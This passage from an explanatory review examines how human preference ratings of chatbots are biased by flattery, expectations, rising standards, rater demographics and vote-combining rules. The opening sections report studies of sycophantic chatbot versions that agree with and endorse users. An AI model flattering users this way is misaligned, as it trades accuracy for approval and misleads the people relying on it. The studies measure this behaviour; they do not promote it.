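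Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the version without special instructions. But the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the version without special instructions, which already agreed with users a great deal.

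*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit, with people's ratings rising as replies went from critical to neutral or supportive, then falling when the replies became openly sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Raters may therefore give developers little reason to increase or reduce current levels of flattery.

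Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of policy, so their experiment doesn't show that people knowingly chose wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may have annoyed people by the way it disagreed. Without relying on approval, a developer can test whether a model sticks to answers known to be correct, as Naveed and Fain did before recruiting anyone.

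### Expectations

What raters have heard about a model may also influence them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first read a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger one and a third about a weaker one.

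Before trying the model, people whose description led them to expect a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those led to expect a weaker one. After they used it to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms, both groups' ratings moved towards the model's real ability, but a gap remained. The quality of their work depended on which model they had used, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

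Changes in people's opinions of a model showed no relation to the quality of their finished work. They were much more closely related to whether the model had met expectations and how capable people felt while using it. However, a modest link between quality and opinion could easily have gone undetected because the quality grades were noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with human grades at only about 0.3. Human graders agreed with each other no better.

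In this experiment, the descriptions pushed people in opposite directions, so averaging everyone's ratings would have removed much of the effect. Outside the laboratory, people hear mostly the same things about a famous model. A successful launch campaign can raise a million users' expectations, and surveying another million will reproduce the resulting bias. A paired comparison doesn't cancel this bias either, because a good reputation helps only one of the two models.

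The remedy is blinding, or hiding from raters which model wrote an answer. Morabito and colleagues recommend either this or asking raters what they expect and adjusting for it. Blinding seems safer, because adjusting the ratings afterwards would not undo the effect of expectations on the conversation itself. In the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more messages, kept them shorter and stayed closer to the model's wording.

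Morabito and colleagues also argue that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure users' expectations at least as much as the model. This overstates the problem for Arena, which ranks models using only blind votes, although a voter may still recognise a model from its style. The problem is more serious for satisfaction surveys and thumbs-up buttons, where users usually know which product they are judging. Blinding does not remove biases towards length, flattery or a confident tone, because these features are in the answer itself.

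### Rising standards

An answer that impressed people in 2023 may disappoint them a year later because they have since used something better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this effect in 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only comparisons between fixed versions of models, such as a dated release of GPT-4 or a model with published weights, so changes in the models were unlikely to explain any change over time in people's verdicts on the same pair.

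Voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, and the overall mean share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site, it rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, although the models had become much better. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023.

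The relative judgements were much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, but Chen and colleagues had few votes from that period.

A voter's standard can rise without changing how they rank the answers. Suppose two answers are worth 4.6 and 5.2, and a voter accepts anything above 5.0. The voter picks the second answer. If the threshold later rises to 5.5, both answers fall below it, but the second is still better by 0.6.

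Rising standards can still affect a leaderboard if it counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as Arena's early code did. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 64% of all votes pick a winner, its total score is 0.64 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 1/2, or about 61%, which gives it a 75-point lead. If rising standards reduce that share to 50%, which would take about seven months at the rate seen in 2024, its score falls to 58% and its lead to 58 points. The stronger model would still be ahead, but its lead would have shrunk even though neither model had changed.

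Chen and colleagues tracked voters by a code derived from their network address. Among about 24,500 of these codes that were active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, so the change did not come only from new people joining. People's first recorded vote was also 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they joined.

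Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, although they would make fixed models fail more often. The rise was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 on easy English prompts. It also continued between changes to the site's interface. The public data don't include the text of the prompts, so a subtler change in what people asked for remains possible. The data also don't show whether voters demanded more or noticed more flaws.

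Adding voters doesn't correct for a rising standard, because the added voters share it. The share of "both are bad" votes in a given month depends on the two models, that month's standard and chance, and a larger crowd reduces only the variation due to chance. Recruiting people who have never voted on the site wouldn't restore the old standard either, because newcomers' first votes already reflect the higher one.

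Evaluators can use fixed reference models, which do not change, to measure shifts in voters' standards. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a chatbot's battles in January and 24% in August. If rejections also rose from 17% to 26% in battles between fixed models, the voters account for the whole nine-point rise, and the evaluator can subtract it instead of concluding that the chatbot became worse.

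Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 fixed models. Before the correction, 17 of them seemed to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. The researchers then estimated each month's standard from battles that did not involve the model in question and subtracted it, which cut the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend, so the standard does not rise by exactly the same amount for every model.

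The correction would be more rigorous if voters also judged a fixed set of saved prompts and answers, because even an unchanged model receives new prompts every month. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted figures next to the raw ones. Evaluators need the adjusted figure to tell whether a chatbot has changed, but should use the raw figure to tell how satisfied users are today, since it reflects their harsher standard.

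## Differences between groups of raters, and what broader recruitment changes

Recruiting different people can help when groups have different preferences and the rater pool contains those groups in the wrong proportions, but it can't remove a bias that everyone shares. The fourth premise of the case for wider pools, that the pool covers the relevant population, rules out sampling bias from wrong proportions. The harm this bias does depends on how much the groups' preferences differ.

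### When the pool has the wrong mix

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B among younger people and 45% among older people. If 70% of the voters are young, A's overall win rate is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% = 55.5%

If only 30% of the population is young, A's win rate in the population would be

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%

The pool puts A about 38 points ahead on Arena's scale, when it should be about 3 points behind. In general, with two groups,

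error = (group's share of the pool − its share of the population) × (difference between the groups' win rates)

Here that is 0.4 × 15, or 6 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of votes, so adding voters of the same mix only narrows the confidence interval. With 100 votes, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 65% and still contains the true value. With 10,000 votes, it runs from 54.5% to 56.5%, and an analyst would wrongly rule out a win for B.

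The same lopsided pool causes little error if the groups mostly agree. If their win rates differed by 2 points instead of 15, the error would be 0.8 points. The error also depends on which population the evaluator wants to measure. If 70% of a chatbot's users are young, this pool already represents those users well, even though its age mix is much different from the census.

### Reweighting the votes

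An evaluator who knows each voter's age can correct this error without collecting new votes. Post-stratification calculates the result for each group, then weights each group by its share of the population. In the example, each young vote counts as 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 of a vote, and each older vote as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 votes. The reweighted win rate is the correct 49.5%.

Reweighting makes the result less precise because it now depends heavily on the smaller group. A thousand votes reweighted in this way are about as informative as 570 votes from a pool that already had the right mix. If only three of the 1,000 voters were older people, each of their votes would count 233 times, and three people would determine 70% of the result. If there were no older voters, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

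Reweighting can also fail when every group is large, because the older people who vote may not be typical of older people. Suppose A wins 55% of votes among older volunteers but would win only 45% among older people in general. The raw result is 58.5%, and reweighting by age lowers it only to 56.5%, still 7 points too high. Reweighting relies on the assumption that, within each age group, the people who voted resemble those who didn't. We can't test that assumption by collecting more votes, since they too come only from people who vote.

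### Pools of volunteers

The assumption is especially doubtful on public voting sites, where people choose whether to take part. If one chatbot user in ten is an AI enthusiast, and enthusiasts are ten times as likely as other users to visit such a site and vote, they would cast just over half of the votes. If the two groups differed by 15 points in how often they preferred one model to another, the site's result would be wrong by more than 6 points. The evaluator would have no official figure for reweighting the votes, because no census counts AI enthusiasts.

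Arena's voters are self-selected, and so are those of compar:IA, a French government website where anyone can compare two unnamed models. Its voters are largely French-speaking, which helps fill a gap in language coverage. But French people who seek out a government website about AI may differ from other French people as much as Arena's American voters differ from other Americans.

Scale AI's Showdown draws on its own network of contributors, many of whom do paid work on training data for language models. Because Scale AI knows something about their backgrounds, it can publish separate rankings for different groups of users. Separate rankings help account for differences in age or country, but not for habits that contributors may have picked up from grading answers as paid work, or for any preference for long answers that every group shares.

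Volunteers also choose the questions. A site popular with programmers will receive many requests for code, and reweighting its voters by age won't add the questions that other people would have asked. A more varied pool therefore changes the questions as well as who judges the answers.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

Paying people to take part should attract more people who aren't especially interested in AI, though it also favours people who are interested in paid online tasks. Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies, uses this approach for its HUMAINE leaderboard. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results for 28 models from 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Prolific recruited similar numbers for each of 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country.

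Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The participant then chose a winner or called a tie on four qualities, such as communication style, and overall. The dataset contains 119,890 of these judgements, five per conversation. That is barely more than one conversation per person, so the results don't depend on the tastes of a few busy raters, but it is also too few to separate a person's lasting taste from noise.

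To turn the verdicts into scores, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model has a general skill plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political group. For a given participant,

advantage of A over B = (A's skill − B's skill) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments)/√3

where a model's adjustments are the sum of those for the participant's own three groups. The chances that A wins, that the participant calls a tie and that B wins are then in the proportions

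e^advantage : ν : e^(−advantage)

where ν measures how readily people call ties on that quality. For two equally matched models, a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%. Those were roughly the observed tie rates for the overall verdict and for "trust, ethics and safety". Most people had apparently seen nothing in an ordinary chat that would let them compare two models' ethics.

The statistical model is hierarchical, so it estimates the groups together instead of one at a time. It pulls an age group's adjustment towards zero when the age groups differ little overall or when that group has little data. This keeps a few unusual votes from producing a large apparent group difference. The final step, post-stratification, sets each AI model's score to its general skill plus the average of its adjustments, weighted by census shares.

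Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement between groups by how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the oldest group in both countries.

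Ranks can exaggerate small differences here, as they do on Arena, because many of the lower-placed models had statistically indistinguishable scores. Random error also shifts ranks from group to group. But Prolific collected similar amounts of data for each group, so chance doesn't easily explain why models' ranks varied about twice as much between age groups as between ethnic groups.

The reason for the age difference is less clear. Participants chose their own topics, and older and younger people may have asked about different things. If Magistral were better at the topics young people choose, it would rank higher among them even if everyone judged answers in the same way. This matters a good deal to an evaluator who hopes to predict how older people would vote on young people's prompts, but not to one who wants to know which model older people prefer for their own purposes.

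The reweighting also simplifies by adding separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, which treats being over 55 as having the same effect on a person's preferences whatever their ethnicity or politics. Petrova and colleagues checked a related pattern, how often people in each combination of groups called a tie. In the United States, adding the separate effects of age and politics accounted for 93% of the variation between groups, so the combination mattered little. In Britain, adding the effects of politics and ethnicity accounted for only about half.

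Some of that shortfall may be noise, because a few combinations are rare. The British data include only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, so a true tie rate of 10% could easily be measured as anything from zero to 20%. Splitting people by age, ethnicity and politics at once would leave nearly half of the combinations with fewer than 100 observations. An evaluator who reweights by more characteristics can rely less on the assumption that their effects add together, but the results then depend more on very small groups.

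All three researchers work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to the kind of demographically balanced samples they recommend. They did publish the data, and others have since reanalysed the votes. The results also don't show that Prolific's participants resemble other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics, an assumption that reweighting depends on.

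### One group choosing for everyone

Differences in rankings may not matter much if every group would still be content with the winning model. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested this by letting different sets of raters choose a model and measuring how well it suited other people. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

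For the experiment, Kirk and colleagues used the British and American participants, whom they had recruited to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They repeated the following steps many times:

1. Draw a small group of raters at random, either from the whole national sample or from one part of it, such as men only.
2. Find the model that this group rated highest on average.
3. Suppose that everyone has to use that model, and calculate the average rating it received from the whole population, or from people outside the group.

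In the first step, the researchers drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population rated poorly. Recruiting more people of any kind helps reduce this risk.

The makeup of the group also mattered. In the American data, the models chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole population. The mixed group's choice was at least as likely as the men's to reach any given level of average satisfaction.

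Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed groups of 100, but worse for people who weren't white. A restricted group can do well on average if its tastes are close to the majority's and its ratings vary less, since its choice then depends less on luck. Because the population is mostly white, an evaluator who checked only the overall result would have concluded that the narrower pool was better and missed the worse result for everyone else.

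No model had more than a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the four answers to an opening message, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone. That seems right, though people who rated another answer slightly higher may have been perfectly happy with the top model's answer, and some would probably have chosen differently if asked again.

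The PRISM rankings varied with where participants came from. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, one of Meta's Llama models seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. The rankings also varied with the subject of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings by chance, so the regional figures, some of which come from small samples, are rough estimates.

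Kirk and colleagues also applied their scoring method to votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and Zephyr did significantly better. This comparison can't isolate the effect of PRISM's more varied participants, because the conversations also differed. PRISM steered people towards values and controversy, whereas Arena users asked more about coding and practical tasks. PRISM also limited answers to about 50 words.

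### Judging what is safe

Raters' backgrounds seem especially likely to matter when they judge whether an answer is harmful. DICES, the collection of safety ratings that Pandita and colleagues resampled, was designed to study this. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes its two parts. For the part with 350 conversations, the researchers tried to recruit equal numbers of Americans for every combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" to any kind of harm made the rater's verdict "unsafe".

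In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters and 59% of all 104 raters. A majority vote would mark the reply as unsafe in the full pool, but not among the white raters alone.

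The researchers picked this striking example from a large collection, and most conversations divide people less neatly by race. When Homan and colleagues analysed all the DICES data (1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India), they found no clear differences between most racial groups with other characteristics held constant. Differences did appear for some combinations of race and gender. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely to. But the "Asian" category, which was separate from "South Asian", had only 24 raters, and the researchers split them again by gender, so a few strict or lenient people could change the result.

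*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, by Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues, reported an earlier stage of this work, in which 40 raters from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did. On about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received 15 to 25 votes. A panel of three or five raters would have reached a majority verdict on every one of these, but a different panel could easily have reached the opposite verdict.

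Nineteen people rated conversations twice, four months apart, answering 25 questions about each conversation. Eleven contradicted themselves at least ten times, which isn't many given the number of questions, but one did so 3,199 times. Some apparent disagreement between groups will come from inconsistent raters like this one, particularly where the groups are small.

A balanced pool may also disagree with experts. In the 350-conversation set, the crowd's majority verdict differed from a trust-and-safety specialist's on 34% of conversations. Only the specialist saw a problem in 30%, and only the crowd did in 4%. The crowd missed many problems if the ratings are meant to apply the specialist's safety policy, but the specialist was too strict if they are meant to reflect what varied members of the public consider unsafe.

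### How much a rater's group explains

Homan and colleagues' analysis gives a first indication of how much of the disagreement between raters comes from their groups. A statistical model that included only which rater gave each rating and which conversation it was for accounted for about 59% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the stage of data collection raised this to just over 60%, and it stayed there when race was allowed to combine with the other characteristics. Those characteristics explain some of the difference between one rater and another, but they add little once the model includes which rater gave each rating.

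Studies that ignore differences between individual raters can easily overstate group effects. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset from 1,484 Americans recruited to match the population on sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. They found that Black raters gave higher scores than raters from other racial groups, that people over 60 gave higher scores than middle-aged people, and that men's and women's scores did not differ significantly. Pei and Jurgens concluded that a demographically balanced pool is important for reducing bias.

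Their analysis accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not for differences in how severe the raters were. Each person rated about 50 comments, so the 13,036 ratings were far from independent. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (*Who and What?*, 2026) repeated the analysis, then gave each rater a personal baseline to account for differences in severity. All the significant group effects disappeared. The table shows the gender and race effects, in points on the five-point scale.

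| Difference in average rating | Estimate, original method | Standard error | Estimate with personal baselines | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters compared with Asian raters | +0.18 | 0.04 | +0.19 | 0.16 |
| Hispanic raters compared with Asian raters | −0.41 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.28 |
| White raters compared with Asian raters | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Non-binary raters compared with men | −0.23 | 0.06 | −0.23 | 0.21 |

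In the reanalysis, the estimates hardly moved, but the standard errors grew by a factor of about three and a half. The difference between Black and Asian raters could now plausibly be anything from −0.13 to +0.50. So 262 people are too few to tell whether race makes a difference, however many comments each of them rates.

Pei and Jurgens also found that white raters' average scores had a correlation of 0.66 with an older set of ratings, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They suggested that white people had probably produced the older ratings. That may be true, but differences in group size could also explain part of the gap. Each comment had fewer than nine raters on average, and most were presumably white because the sample matched the American population. An average over one or two people is noisier than an average over six, and noise lowers a correlation.

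In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues looked at four datasets of hateful or offensive language and included features of both the texts and the raters. In POPQUORN and in a hate-speech dataset, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some had an effect on particular kinds of text. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. A rater's group may therefore matter for some items and not others, and an average over all items will not show this. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed some real ones.

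They also split the 4,309 raters in another dataset, D3CODE, into two random groups with nearly the same mix of backgrounds. Only about half of the detected effects appeared in both groups. Two pools whose recorded backgrounds match the population equally well can therefore still produce different results.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing people's backgrounds helps a model predict their ratings. They trained a model on about 112,000 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, with a separate component for each person that learned from that person's other ratings. They then added components for groups, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, and compared the results with a version that assigned people to groups at random. Neither version was significantly better than the original model. For women's ratings, the prediction scores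 out of 100 were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

The ecological fallacy in the title is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. But this test makes it hard to show a benefit from group information, because if the computer already has a woman's ratings of 20 other comments, her gender adds little.

A fairer test is to predict the ratings of people who were not in the model's training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran this test on ratings from 2,614 people in five datasets, including POPQUORN and DICES. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and a number identifying the rater. When the texts were new but the raters were in the training data, demographic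 information improved predictions somewhat and identity numbers improved them much more. When the raters were new, demographic information made almost no difference.

The researchers found that the apparent benefit of background information for familiar raters came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics nobody else in the test data shared. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the computer can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. However, the researchers also cite work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic information improved predictions and identity numbers did not.

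Sampling bias can still matter despite these results, because a characteristic that barely predicts individual votes can change the result of a close contest. In the opening example, A won 60% of votes among the young and 45% among the old. In a population that is 30% young, age explains only about 2% of the variation in individual votes, so guessing a person's vote from their age would be hardly better than chance. But individual tastes average out over thousands of votes and the difference between age groups does not, so the wrong age mix moved the total by 6 points and reversed the winner.

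In the studies of individual differences, people within a group vary so much that an evaluator should recruit more than a few to represent it. Estimating a model's win rate within one group to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 votes, ideally each from a different person. For HUMAINE's 22 groups, that would be about 8,500 votes for a single pair of models if each vote counted towards only one group. An evaluator could use fewer by counting each vote towards several groups, or by using a statistical model that shares information between groups. But a panel with one member from each group would mostly measure the individual tastes of its 22 members.

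### Different people, similar answers

A varied pool of raters shows little about how people's preferences differ if the answers they compare are all alike. For example, when a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If both models offer secular comfort, religious and non-religious raters can only choose between two secular replies, and they may vote the same way.

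In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, examined how common this is. They used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival" values) to an emphasis on personal autonomy ("self-expression" values). For each of 60 everyday prompts, they prepared two answers at opposite ends of a scale and one in between, and added an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The polling company YouGov showed 20 of the prompts to each of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

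In every country, people's choices covered all four combinations of values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used a model to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter, which contained only 41% of people's scores.

The spread among people is probably somewhat exaggerated. Only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two scales, and the main analysis dropped any prompt where the person picked the ordinary Llama answer. Someone who clicked at random on so few prompts would often score far from the middle. But noise in people's choices doesn't explain why 21 models gave such similar answers.

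This sameness limits what a preference dataset can record. Developers usually get the answers that raters compare by running one or more models several times. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, when one model generated four answers this way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. Suppose 80% of religious raters and 30% of other raters pick the traditional answer whenever there is one, and the two groups vote alike when there isn't. The groups then differ by 50 percentage points on the prompts that offer a traditional answer but by only 7.5 points over the whole dataset, so an analyst might easily conclude that religion hardly matters.

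As a remedy, they propose asking a model once for four answers that "represent diverse values", instead of asking for four answers separately. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. When they tried it, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that reflected survival values rose from 30% to 53%. In the example above, the difference between religious and other raters over the whole dataset would grow from 7.5 to 30 points.

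They then tested whether deliberately varying the answers helps a model learn a preference. They built three datasets from PRISM's prompts: one with separately generated answers from a single Llama model, one with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one with deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model. A model judge chose the answer it judged closest to a given value, such as tradition, so the preference was fixed even if the judge sometimes misread an answer. Training on the separately generated answers or on those from 21 models barely changed the models' behaviour. After training on the varied answers, the models beat their original versions on the chosen value about 70–90% of the time.

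This test used no human raters, and the same judge both chose the training answers and scored the results. The test is still good evidence about the answers, because the judge's preferences were the same for all three datasets. PRISM's raters were unusually varied, but the answers they saw left out much of what they might have disagreed about.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions differ. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so it is easier to separate a person's taste from their group's.

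Deliberately varied answers are useful for learning what people want, but a leaderboard has to show raters the answers that models normally give. If all of those are secular, even a representative pool of raters can only rank secular answers against each other. The evaluator could include a fixed answer that reflects other values in some comparisons, much as the five-country survey did, and count how often raters prefer it to the models' normal answers.

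## How the rule for combining votes can favour some raters

A representative pool of raters can still produce a biased result, because the evaluator has to choose a rule for combining their votes, and that rule can favour some raters over others. The fifth premise of the case for wider pools is that the rule adds no bias. The choice of rule matters most when one group of raters consistently has different preferences from the rest.

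### Majority vote and a steady minority

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a pool in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Suppose every item offers one answer of each kind, and the evaluator draws a random panel for each item and records only the majority's choice. The answer with caveats then wins on about 35% of items with panels of three, 25% with panels of eleven and 2% with panels of 101.

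These percentages come from the jury theorem with p = 0.6. Here, neither answer is correct, so a larger panel only removes the little influence the minority had.

If the losing 40% rotated evenly among raters, everyone would get their way on 60% of the items, whereas a fixed minority would get its way on almost none. The majority labels look the same in both cases, so the evaluator can only tell them apart by knowing who cast each vote. Losses can also accumulate. If 60–40 majorities decide formality, level of detail and tone, and preferences on the three are unrelated, only 22% of people get what they want on all three, and 6% get it on none.

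Training a reward model on every individual vote keeps the 60–40 split in the data, but the trained language model may still give direct answers almost every time, because training can amplify a mild preference.

The problem also affects safety ratings. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. It suggests combining the groups' rules, so that an item counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects small groups but also combines every group's false alarms. If ten groups each wrongly flag 5% of harmless items, independently, the combined rule flags about 40% of them.

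### Opposed groups behind one score

A Bradley–Terry score takes account of the size of each majority, so a minority's votes do reduce the winner's lead. They may still have no effect on the order. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, illustrate this with two imaginary populations that choose between six models, a to f:

- **A divided population.** 60% of people rank the models from a down to f, and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order.
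- **A mixed population.** There are ten equal groups with varied tastes. Half of the people like a best, 30% like b best and 20% like c best.

In both populations, 60% of people prefer the alphabetically earlier model in every pair, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f for both. The top three include each person's favourite in the mixed population, but in the divided population they are the three models that 40% of people like least.

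More votes can't solve this, because the pooled votes would still be identical. The evaluator needs several comparisons from each person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers, not just votes on pairs. Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three conversations each, so there are few comparisons per person to use.

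Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if no model outside it is preferred to every model on it by more than 1/k of users. In the divided population, 40% prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is over the one-third limit for a top three, so the Bradley–Terry list is not locally stable. The example shows that fitting one score per model can leave out a large group even with unlimited votes and no careless raters.

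They also designed a ranking method that asks each user for several comparisons, and proved that it comes within a constant factor of the standard. The guarantee is weak for short lists because the factor for a single list is at least 16. For a top ten, the limit on dissatisfied users would be at least 160%, so the guarantee provides no useful bound.

The method did much better in simulations based on Arena data. Haghtalab and colleagues gave each of 20 prompt categories its own ranking of 20 models, then generated users whose tastes clustered around these rankings. When users followed their category's ranking closely, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed the standard. When users varied more, only the top five failed, and when they varied a great deal, no list failed. The new method's lists passed at every level of variation. However, some of the differences between category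 rankings were probably noise that the simulation treated as lasting taste.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when voters differ and every pair of options counts equally, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking them by their average win rate against all the others. Arena's reweighting is meant to make every pair count equally. A language model can therefore come first even if most people prefer some other model to it.

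A reward model can do worse, because it has to calculate scores from features of the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation designed to expose this, with 60% of voters holding one set of tastes and 40% another. Everyone preferred one option to another, yet a simple Bradley–Terry reward model ranked that pair the wrong way round more often as data accumulated, and every time once there were enough comparisons per pair. A leaderboard that gives each model its own score would rank the pair correctly, because an option that everyone prefers to another also has the higher average win rate.

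### Maximal lotteries

One alternative to ranking models in a single order is a maximal lottery, a method from voting theory that Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. A lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing a model, such as model 1 half of the time and model 2 the other half. A lottery is maximal if no model beats it on average.

Their example has three models and two groups of users, English and Spanish speakers. A win margin is the share of people who prefer one model minus the share who prefer the other, so a margin of 0.6 means an 80–20 vote. Each pooled margin is the average of the two groups' margins, weighted by group size.

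| Margin | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Pool with 60% English | Pool with 40% English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 over model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 over model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 1 over model 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

With 60% English speakers, model 1 leads model 3 by 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. Model 1 beats both rivals, so the maximal lottery always chooses it. Any lottery that sometimes chose another model would lose to model 1 on average.

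With 40% English speakers, the last margin changes sign and the majorities form a cycle: model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. Every model now loses to another, and any lottery that leaves out one of the three also loses to one of them, so all three probabilities, p₁, p₂ and p₃, must be above zero.

The lottery's margin against each model must then be exactly zero. None can be negative, because no model beats a maximal lottery. None can be positive either, because the lottery ties with itself, and that tie is a weighted average of its margins against the three models. This gives

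against model 1: −0.6p₂ + 0.12p₃ = 0, so p₃ = 5p₂

against model 2: 0.6p₁ − 0.6p₃ = 0, so p₁ = p₃

against model 3: −0.12p₁ + 0.6p₂ = 0, so p₁ = 5p₂

The probabilities are in the ratio 5 : 1 : 5 and add up to 1, so they are 5/11, 1/11 and 5/11.

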